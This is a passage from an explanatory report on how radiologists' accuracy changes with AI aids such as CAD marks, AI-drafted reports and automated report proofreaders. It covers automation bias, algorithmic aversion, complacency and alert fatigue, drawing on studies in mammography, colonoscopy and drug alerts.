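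*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered a later period, 2003 to 2009, with 625,625 mammograms and 271 radiologists. Specificity was now practically the same with CAD (91.6%) as without it (91.4%). Sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD (85.3%) than without it (87.3%). Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

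That last comparison rules out differences between radiologists as an explanation, but not differences between clinics or between the women examined. It is consistent with the omission errors in the experiments but cannot prove that radiologists made the same errors in practice. Together, the two studies suggest that radiologists learned to dismiss false marks within a few years but may have kept missing cancers that the software did not mark. The change from film to digital images and improvements in the software could also explain the difference.

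Today's AI is much more accurate than CAD was, and an accurate AI can improve radiologists' average sensitivity even while making them much worse at finding the cancers it misses. Suppose readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points when the AI fails to mark a cancer, as in the July 2026 experiment. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, its marks need to raise sensitivity for those cancers by only about 3.6 points to make up for the loss on the other 10%. If it marks only 70%, they need to raise it by nearly 14 points.

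### Radiologists who start from an AI draft

Some newer systems read the image and draft the report. The radiologist then has to find mistakes in the draft, which is closer to proofreading than looking at marks on an image is.

Mistakes in AI drafts are often omissions. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists compared AI reports with originals written by other radiologists. Similar shares of the AI reports and the originals contained a wrong sentence (12.3% and 11.0%), but more of the AI reports had an omission (12.7% and 8.0%). Omissions are harder to notice than wrong sentences because the radiologist has to search the image as if there were no draft.

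*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested whether radiologists catch such mistakes. Three radiologists edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, and half the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. The drafts cut the average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, and the number of clinically significant errors in the final reports did not change significantly. But with only three readers, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

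In *Astra* (2026), six radiologists with up to ten years' experience wrote CT reports with and without the AI system Astra. With it, they worked faster and wrote better reports. The researchers still recommend training radiologists to use its output critically and studying the diseases for which it tends to raise false alarms or omit findings.

The largest study comes from Aidoc, the company whose software featured in the CT study of unopened AI results. Its drafting tool, First Read, is still investigational, although American regulators gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That designation speeds up the review of a promising device and is not an approval. In November 2026 Aidoc released a preliminary comparison of more than 20,000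 cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which ones had started from a First Read draft. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives these rates of disagreements likely to matter for the patient:

| Type of scan | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

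If the gap is due to the drafts, First Read prevented about 20 significant errors in every 1,000 CT reports and 15 in every 1,000 chest X-ray reports. That would be a large benefit, and the blinding makes it more credible. But Aidoc has an interest in the result, and the comparison is fair only if the radiologists and cases were similar in both groups.

Deference could even explain part of the benefit, since a radiologist who accepts a draft that is better than their own first impression improves the report. The overall rates combine good and bad drafts. To measure automation bias, Aidoc would have to take the cases where the draft was wrong and compare the final reports with those of radiologists who read the same scans unaided.

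### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, which it describes as rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm.

The main evidence that radiologists underuse AI comes from economists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had about 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so they should have gained a lot from it, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was confident and fell when it was uncertain.

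Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In a made-up example, a radiologist puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 16. The new odds would then be 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. A radiologist who gives the prediction only half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 4, the square root of 16, and ends up at 50%. On average, the radiologists in the experiment gave the AI too little weight in this sense.

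The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, a mistake that can make them defer too much. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so both may be reacting to the same faint line. The AI's prediction then adds less than it seems to, because the radiologist has already counted that line. A radiologist who undervalues AI in general can therefore still move too far towards it on a particular scan.

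*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) also points to underuse of AI. Residents and medical students wrote chest X-ray reports as free text, in a structured form, or in a structured form that AI had already filled in. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* reports that the pre-filled form improved accuracy. Yet the AI alone did better than the readers it helped, so they would have scored higher overall by accepting its answers unchanged.

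Looking at less of the image is not always harmful. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI looked longer at the abnormal areas, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. In the July 2026 experiment, radiologists looked less and were less accurate because it singled out cancers that the AI had missed. In both cases, radiologists looked where the AI directed them, and their accuracy depended on whether the AI was right.

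The effect of AI also differs widely between radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that some improved with AI while others got worse. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than strong ones. Wrong AI predictions lowered performance overall. The sample size makes this better evidence about experience than the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, but the study measured the overall benefit of AI, not only resistance to its mistakes.

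Povyakalo, Alberdi's co-author, and his colleagues found a different pattern when they reanalysed the British CAD trial. CAD raised sensitivity to the easier cancers by about 1.6 percentage points for the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy breasts, but lowered sensitivity to the 15 hardest cancers by about 14.5 points for the six best readers. Those six are a small group that the researchers picked out after the trial, but the result is a reason not to assume that CAD can't make the best radiologists less accurate. It also shows how a trial can find no average effect when the software helps some readers and hinders others.

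### Following a wrong flag

When software wrongly flags a report for naming the wrong knee, the radiologist only has to reread a sentence to check, which is far easier than checking a BI-RADS category. The aneurysm study and the later CAD figures suggest that experienced radiologists resist wrong advice well when they can look at what the software is pointing to, so they will probably rarely change correct text because of a false flag. No published experiment appears to have measured how often they do.

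Some flags are harder to check. If the findings describe fluid in the left lung and the impression puts it in the right, one of them is wrong, but the radiologist has to remember the image or reopen it to know which. If the checker also proposes a correction, it may pick the wrong side. A radiologist who accepts that correction signs a report that names the wrong lung in both places, with no contradiction left to reveal the error. A count of false flags would not include this case, because the flag itself was correct. The risk is greater for an attending who signs a resident's draft after only a quick look at the scan.

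Flags about interpretation resemble a BI-RADS suggestion even more. A language model's argument for a stronger conclusion about a finding may be fluent, and no single word proves it wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul studied readers who received diagnoses and reasons from language models. Good reasons helped readers accept correct advice but could also make them rely on wrong suggestions. Song and colleagues think expertise may protect against "persuasive but incorrect rationales". If so, residents would be more at risk from these flags, as inexperienced readers were in the aneurysm study.

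### Relying on a checker's silence

Flags that are easy to verify do not protect against errors the checker misses. If a report names the wrong knee and the checker does not flag it, nothing directs the radiologist to that sentence, just as CAD did not direct radiologists to the cancers it left unmarked.

Trusting the absence of a flag can be more reasonable with an AI proofreader than it was with CAD. In the Kunming study, only about one unflagged report in 2,000 still had an error of the kinds the model looked for. But the absence of a flag gives no information about errors that can be found only by checking the image, such as a wrongly dictated nodule size.

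Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some omission errors occurred because readers noticed a cancer but dismissed it when the software had not marked it. This is plausible for a faint shadow, which may or may not be cancer, but it should be less of a problem when AI checks text. A radiologist who notices "right" where the report should say "left" will correct it whether or not the checker has flagged it. The lack of a flag could change the radiologist's decision only in doubtful cases, such as whether a minor finding belongs in the impression.

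In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A radiologist may likewise feel surer of a report when the AI flags nothing, without having reread any of it.

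A flag in one part of a report may draw attention away from an error elsewhere. In Alberdi's study, readers using the program got 53% right on cancers where it had marked only the wrong place, compared with 66% for readers without it. Similarly, a radiologist might fix a flagged spelling mistake in the findings, see the warning disappear and sign the report with the wrong side still in the impression.

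The readers in all of these experiments missed more abnormalities when the AI marked nothing, even though they were doing the central task of their profession and knew they were being studied. Rereading a finished report is duller work, and radiologists do it with the next scan already waiting. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions, where tasks compete for attention.

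## Whether radiologists stop proofreading their own reports

No published study appears to have measured whether radiologists proofread less once they have a checker. The nearest evidence is from the hospital in Wuhan, where final reports improved sharply and several radiologists said they had become more careful. The evidence for complacency comes from other people who check things with a machine's help: students with a spelling checker, doctors who answer patients' messages, and specialists who search the bowel for growths.

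### More careful radiologists in Wuhan

Pan and colleagues found that 0.85% of final reports contained an error in the 16 months after the pop-up checker was introduced, down from 4.19% in the year before. The rate fell by nearly four-fifths for X-ray, CT and MRI reports alike.

A checker that tells radiologists about a mistake within seconds may teach them not to repeat it, rather than make them complacent. Some radiologists in Pan and colleagues' study said they had become more careful. Pan and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that heart MRI examinations became shorter when staff reported how long each one took.

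But avoiding slips while dictating is different from rereading the report afterwards. A radiologist who has learned to say "left knee" correctly makes fewer errors and may therefore see less need to reread. The researchers' questionnaire could not distinguish more careful dictation from rereading, because it asked the 46 radiologists about satisfaction, productivity, stress and whether they preferred to use the checker, but not about rereading.

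Forty-three of the 46 agreed that the checker made them more productive. It runs after the radiologist submits the report, so it cannot speed up dictation. It may save time because fewer reports come back for correction, but radiologists could also be saving time by rereading less.

The study had no control group, but the researchers fitted a regression to the monthly error rates that adjusted for the number of reports, the share of MRI scans, night work and the radiologists' seniority. The checker was still associated with fewer errors. The regression did not adjust for any improvement already under way, or for anything else that changed at the hospital in mid-2023. Pan and colleagues plan randomised trials.

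### How the Wuhan errors were counted

The checker itself probably counted the errors, since Pan and colleagues had too few people to review 1.4 million reports by hand. If so, both error rates leave out any errors the checker cannot detect.

The published error rate could have fallen even if every radiologist in Wuhan had stopped rereading reports on the day the checker arrived, because the checker would still have caught most of the errors it can detect and radiologists would have corrected them. A lower rate therefore doesn't rule out complacency. An increase in wrongly dictated measurements would not have appeared anywhere.

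The accuracy test adds to the doubt. Two radiologists found 506 errors in 1,000 final reports from the first period. The published accuracy of 87.3% matches exactly if 506 reports had one error each and the other 494 had none, so about half the reports contained an error. The paper describes the sample as random, but at that period's error rate, a random sample would have contained about 42 reports with errors.

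The mix of errors also differs. Wrong-side errors made up 7% of the errors in the sample but only about 1.4% of those counted in the whole first period. The most likely explanation is that the researchers chose a sample with extra errors, especially rare ones, which is a reasonable way to test a checker. If the sample really was random, the 4.19% figure excludes more than nine-tenths of the errors.

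The false flags in the sample don't match the published counts either. The checker wrongly flagged 58 of the 494 error-free reports, or 12%. At that rate, it would have raised false flags on far more than 4.19% of all reports, so the published counts are probably not the raw output of the version tested. Perhaps the error-free reports in the sample were unusually hard to check, or staff removed some false flags before counting.

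The software also changed. Pan and colleagues describe a "dynamic hot-fix mechanism" that lets it learn from feedback and avoid repeating its mistakes. If an updated checker counted the errors in the second period, part of the fall in errors could come from fewer false flags rather than better reports.

The fall is so large that the checker very probably removed many spelling mistakes, by far the most common type of error counted. The study does not show how many errors the drafts contained when radiologists submitted them, so it cannot show whether radiologists changed how they edit their own reports.

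### A spelling checker that cost good writers their advantage

In 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems in Pittsburgh, and his colleagues published the best-known experiment on automated proofreading. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter's 15 test passages were five errors that Word underlined, five errors that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it underlined. The researchers used university admission tests to divide the students into groups with stronger and weaker verbal ability.

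| Type of passage | Effect of switching the checker on |
|---|---|
| Errors that Word underlined | Both groups corrected more, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones |
| Errors that Word missed | The stronger students left about twice as many and did no better than the weaker ones |
| Correct passages that Word underlined | Both groups spoiled more of them |

The middle row comes closest to demonstrating complacency in proofreading. The stronger students could find these errors without the checker, but those who had it on overlooked many of them.

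Early results for 33 undergraduates looked even worse. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the stronger students averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while the weaker students averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. The letter in the published experiment had only 15 test passages, so the early count presumably included other mistakes, such as ones the students introduced.

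The experiment exaggerates the harm of relying on a good checker, because the researchers chose a letter in which Word missed as many errors as it found. The Kunming checker missed only about 1% of the erroneous reports. If radiologists relied on it as heavily as the students relied on Word, they would miss few extra errors of the types it looks for, but they could miss many more errors that only the image reveals.

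The students were also correcting somebody else's letter, with nothing at stake. Radiologists know what they meant to say and remember the image. This should help them notice when a report names the wrong side, though it can also lead them to read what they intended instead of what is written.

The timing of the warnings also matters. Word underlined errors while the students read, so they could skip from one underlined passage to the next. Radiologists can do the same with PowerScribe One's underlining. In Wuhan, the marks appear only after submission, so they cannot guide the first rereading.

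### Doctors who sent AI drafts with errors in them

Some doctors now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and are supposed to correct the drafts before sending them. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35–45% sent each faulty draft unedited.

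These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without catching its error. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something and still left the error in. A radiologist who rewords a sentence in the findings may likewise overlook a left-right error in the impression.

The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show that AI made anyone less careful. The doctors also worked remotely and without the full patient records, which would have made some errors harder to recognise. Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of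 the ones they used.

The comparison with report checking is also loose, because these doctors were correcting text that a machine had written, whereas a radiologist with a checker writes the report and the machine then checks it. Their task was closer to that of a radiologist who starts from an AI draft, or an attending who signs a resident's report.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, mainly to find growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can now mark possible polyps on the live video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors who were used to this AI did without it.

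*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a 2025 Stanford commentary by Margaret Zhou, describes the study. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

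A fall of six percentage points in three months would be serious, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI. It also notes that the season or the mix of patients could have contributed to the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

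Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. However, the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate slightly, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. But the average number of advanced adenomas found, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change.

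The study drew several letters. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that a doctor who leaves part of a task to a reliable tool may use the freed attention well, for instance by checking that the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. By the same argument, a radiologist who stops hunting for typing mistakes might spend longer on the scan. Van de Sande and colleagues think relying on a tool in this way becomes unsafe only when the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not provide definitive conclusions.

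A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
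|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for patient differences, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than at the start, and three found them more often. The trial could still have missed a modest loss of skill, particularly among the inexperienced doctors, because some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

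Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that both results could be right. When the Polish doctors did examinations without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the doctors in the Norwegian trial no longer had it. So any loss might last only while AI is in regular use. Radiology would be more like the Polish case, because a hospital that buys a checker normally leaves it on.

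Two other studies are reassuring but limited. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

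The Polish result suggests that the doctors had lost some ability, or the habit of searching hard. Even so, it would not establish complacency, because the doctors knew that the AI was off. Complacency occurs while the AI is on and can disappear as soon as it is switched off. After a year with a checker, radiologists are unlikely to forget how to spot a wrong word, but they are more likely to get out of the habit of looking for one.

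### When a senior colleague will check the report

Senior radiologists have reviewed residents' reports since long before AI, so residents could show whether people proofread less when somebody else will check their work. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort because others share the task. But no study seems to have compared how carefully residents proofread with and without a senior review to follow.

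In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) tracked the changes that senior radiologists, as second readers, made to 78,625 reports by residents at a teaching hospital in Basel. The seniors added or deleted an average of 4.1 words per report, with more than six in CT and MRI reports and only 0.2 in X-ray reports. The words they changed most often were "left", "right", "one" and "none", each about once in every 9 to 14 reports. The reports were in German, where "one" (*eine*) and "none" (*keine*) differ by a single letter.

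So residents regularly sent their seniors reports in which a finding could be on the wrong side, or present when it should be absent. They might have missed the same errors even if no one else was going to check. A fairer test would compare the same doctors' last drafts as residents with their first reports as attendings, when no one reviews their work. If they missed fewer errors after promotion, the senior's review had probably made them less careful, though their added experience could also have helped.

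Each report at the hospital in Kunming also had two readers, a junior radiologist who wrote it and a senior one who reviewed it. After review, 4.6% of reports still contained errors, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Each reader may have relied on the other, or both may have missed the same errors.

### The errors that would get through

The harm from complacency depends on which errors the checker misses. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, a radiologist and a resident made four copies of each of 256 reports and put a different type of error in each copy. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, detected 66.5% of the 1,024 errors. The table combines its results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports.

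| Type of error | Example | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | A lesion moves from the right side of the brain to the left | 68% | 82 of 256 |
| Impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 150 of 256 |
| Contradiction | A cancer treatment report changes from "stable" to "progressive" | 79% | 54 of 256 |
| Unsuitable advice | An urgent scan for a patient with normal findings | 78% | 57 of 256 |

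A radiologist who left all the proofreading to GPT-4.1 would have signed 343 of the faulty reports. The model missed most errors like "metal calcifications", which the researchers expected any radiologist to recognise immediately as nonsense. Even a quick reread would therefore catch many of the errors it missed.

GPT-4.1 is now old, and the researchers tested it with a plain prompt and no examples. They warn against treating the result as the best that a language model can do. Llama 3.3, which detected only 54% of the same errors, did much better in another study that gave it more guidance. *RadCoT* describes a prompt that has a model review a report in six steps, as a radiologist might. The prompt raised the average F1 score of seven models from 0.77 to 0.85 on 1,200 reports, 900 of which contained real errors. (F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, and its maximum is 1.) Llama 3.3 reached 0.89.

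Other models have also detected more. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of Chinese reports, and it detected between 83% and 94% of the errors. Qwen3 detected an even higher share in Kunming, but the list of error types there had no category for impossible findings, so the result does not show whether Qwen3 would detect metal in the wrong place. The 1,024 faulty reports are public, so anyone could test a current model on them.

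A good AI checker may already be better than radiologists at finding errors that show in the text. The Kunming researchers gave 300 faulty reports to Qwen3 and to three radiologists with 3 to 10 years' experience. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists. The radiologists had no images and had to classify each error as well as notice it, so their scores understate how well people proofread their own work. The results still suggest that a hospital with such a checker would lose little if radiologists stopped looking for misnumbered lines.

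### How much proofreading a hospital can afford to lose

The earlier example with 40 errors compared careful rereading with none at all. Most complacent radiologists would probably still reread their reports, but less carefully, so a useful calculation is how far self-editing could decline before a checker did more harm than good.

Suppose radiologists make 100 errors while dictating, 60 of types that the checker looks for and 40 of other types. Before the checker is introduced, radiologists catch 70% of both kinds, leaving 30 errors in the signed reports. Once in use, the checker catches 86% of the 60 errors it looks for, the same share as the Wuhan checker caught in its test. This example assumes that radiologists act on every correct flag and that the errors they miss are no harder for the checker to catch than any others.

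The 70% and the 60 are guesses. Radiologists in the Cologne test did better than 70%, but they knew they were looking for errors. Busy radiologists who reread their own reports probably catch fewer.

| Errors caught by self-editing | Left within the checker's scope | Left outside its scope | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, no checker | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 70% | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 60% | 3 | 16 | 19 |
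| 50% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 38% | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 20% | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| 0% | 8 | 40 | 48 |

If self-editing stays as it was, the checker halves the number of errors. Radiologists can then become much less careful before the total returns to its old level, which happens when they catch only about 38% of their errors. The general formula is:

Break-even self-editing = 1 − (share missed before the checker) ÷ (1 − scope × sensitivity)

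With the numbers above, this is 1 − 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.60 × 0.86), or 0.38.

At that point, the total number of errors is the same as before, but errors outside the checker's scope have risen from 12 to 25, while those within it have fallen from 18 to 5. A hospital that used its checker to count errors would see a drop of more than two-thirds. Even if radiologists stopped editing their own reports entirely, the hospital would still count fewer than half as many errors as before. A change of this kind could have happened in Wuhan without showing in the figures.

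The doubling matters more if the errors outside the checker's scope are more serious. A misspelt word rarely harms anyone, but a tumour reported as 9 mm instead of 5 mm may appear to have grown, which could change the patient's treatment. If each error outside the scope counts as three errors within it, the break-even point rises from 38% to about 58%, leaving radiologists much less room to become careless.

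Other assumptions move the break-even point too:

- If radiologists dismiss half of the correct flags, it rises to about 60%. Alert fatigue therefore makes complacency more dangerous.
- If only 40 of the 100 errors are within the checker's scope, it is about 54%.
- If the checker finds 99% of the errors within its scope, it falls to about 26%.

Radiologists and the checker probably don't miss errors independently, since some errors are hard for both. Suppose the checker finds 93% of the errors that a careful radiologist would have caught but only 70% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is still 86%, but when radiologists are careful, 17 errors remain instead of 15. If radiologists become careless, the extra errors they miss within the checker's scope are mostly easy ones, which it usually catches. The break-even point therefore moves only slightly, to about 41%.

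### How to measure self-editing

The Basel method could be adapted to measure self-editing directly. The hospital's reporting system labels each report as written, preliminary or approved. Every 15 minutes, Vosshenrich and colleagues' tool collects the current text of all reports and compares the versions word by word. The published study measured the senior's editing by comparing the resident's preliminary report with the text the senior approved. The tool also stores the earlier drafts, but the researchers did not analyse them.

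To study self-editing, a hospital would need three versions of each report: the raw dictation, the text at the moment the radiologist submits it, and the signed report. The changes between the first two are the radiologist's own work, and those between the last two include the response to the checker. The software would have to save a copy at each step. A copy every 15 minutes would miss most of these changes, because a radiologist can dictate, correct and sign a short report in less time. Basel's tool also doesn't track reports that attendings dictate and sign immediately.

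If radiologists became complacent, the share of errors in the raw dictation that they remove before submitting the report (70% in the example) would fall after the checker is introduced. Counting edits would not be enough to detect this, because better speech recognition reduces the number of edits without any change in care, and the doctors who edited faulty messages often left the error in.

Researchers would have to find those errors without relying on the checker, and for some reports they would also have to look at the images. The work is manageable, because detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would require about 350 errors from before the checker was introduced and 350 from after. If one dictated report in ten contains an error, researchers would need to read about 3,500 reports from each period, or somewhat more because radiologists' habits differ. Introducing the checker in one department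 before another would provide the control group that the Wuhan study lacked.

The method works best when the checker runs after the radiologist submits the report, as in Wuhan. A checker that underlines errors during dictation affects the text before the radiologist has finished, so no version of the report shows what they would have corrected without it.

In that case, it would help to switch the checker off on randomly chosen days. The Polish centres already assigned AI to examinations by date, and a hospital could do the same with reports. If radiologists know the checker is off, they may reread more carefully, and the test would show whether they can still proofread, much like the colonoscopy studies. If they don't know, they will proofread as usual, and the errors in their reports would show how much they normally leave to the checker. Few would notice the absence of a checker that raises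 only one flag a day. To protect patients, the software could keep running in the background and release its flags soon after sign-off, once researchers had saved the uncorrected text.

The hospital would also need figures from before it bought the checker. Budzyń and colleagues pointed out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that use those same doctors as the comparison group will exaggerate its benefit. In the example, suppose the share of errors that radiologists correct themselves has fallen from 70% to 50%. Then 50 errors remain on days without the checker and 24 on days with it, so the checker appears to cut errors by more than half. But only 30 errors remained before the hospital had the checker, so the real reduction is a fifth.

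## Whether design can reduce both false alarms and complacency

If a checker scores how likely each report is to contain an error, a hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score at which a flag appears. But the checker then misses more errors, and radiologists who seldom see it make a mistake have more reason to treat an unflagged report as approved.

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 reports. At the low threshold, radiologists see so many false flags that they dismiss half of the correct ones. At the high threshold, they dismiss one in seven of the correct flags. In the last column, they have also begun to reread less carefully, so their drafts contain 30 errors instead of 20.

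| | Low threshold | High threshold, same rereading | High threshold, less rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| False flags | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 14 | 21 |
| PPV | 15% | 58% | 68% |
| Correct flags that radiologists dismiss | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Errors that the checker misses | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Errors in the signed reports | 11 | 8 | 12 |

At the low threshold, the checker had flagged 9 of the 11 errors that remain, so alert fatigue accounts for most of them. The higher threshold reduces the total to 8, even though the checker now misses 6 errors instead of 2. If radiologists then reread less, the total rises to 12, which is worse than before the hospital raised the threshold. The PPV would not show this, because it rises when radiologists become careless and their drafts contain more errors for the checker to find.

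Better software can ease the trade-off. Kim and colleagues' three-pass method found every error that the single prompt found, plus two more, and raised fewer than half as many flags. But the problem in the last column remains.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview, a hospital in Baltimore, in effect raised its threshold for drug interaction alerts by keeping those about severe interactions and no longer showing those about intermediate ones. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before the change with the five months after it. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To separate the responses to different types of alert, they looked at orders that had set off only one alert.

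| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

Once most of the interaction alerts were gone, staff accepted duplicate-drug alerts as often as before and allergy alerts slightly less often. The hospital had hoped they would pay more attention to the other alerts.

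The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without anyone paying more attention. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the others, removing the others would have produced the same rise. Staff still overrode 96% of interaction alerts when all of them were severe. They also accepted 223 fewer alerts in total, and Knight and colleagues did not assess how many of those 223 would have protected a patient.

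### Ranking flags by severity

A hospital can keep minor flags but show them as underlines in the text, and use pop-ups only for serious errors. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently by severity and put a hard stop on the most severe, while the other displayed them all the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other.

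Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers, compared with 34% at the hospital without them. The hard stop probably explains much of that gap. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence for tiering because they had no hard stop. Doctors accepted 29% of them at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. But the study compared two hospitals and wasn't randomised, so differences between their doctors or patients could also explain the results.

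*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts on drug alerts regard tiers as one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but have not agreed on how many levels there should be or what to call them. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares three interaction databases, still calls for a common way to classify severity.

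Sorting errors by severity may be easier to start in radiology. Zhou and colleagues used two severity levels and called an error clinically significant if it could change the meaning of the report and mislead the doctor reading it. By that definition, 808 of the 1,431 errors in their main test were significant, so a checker that interrupted only for these would raise a little over half as many correct pop-ups as one that flagged every error. The three best models sorted errors by severity with F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.93. A score of 0.90 could mean that a model misses one in ten significant errors and that one in ten of the errors it calls significant is minor.

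*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* proposes alerts for factual errors that the model is confident about and prompts for interpretive ones. The table applies this rule to the paper's own types of error.

| Type of error | Example | Qwen3's F1 score | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The impression mentions a nodule that the findings do not | 0.89 | Prompt |
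| Contradiction | The findings describe a fracture and the impression denies it | 0.83 | Prompt |
| Wrong side | A fracture of the right shin becomes one of the left | 0.94 | Alert |
| Wrong word | A misspelling | 0.98 | Alert |
| Other factual error | A misnumbered line, or 5 cm for 5 mm | 1.00 | Alert |

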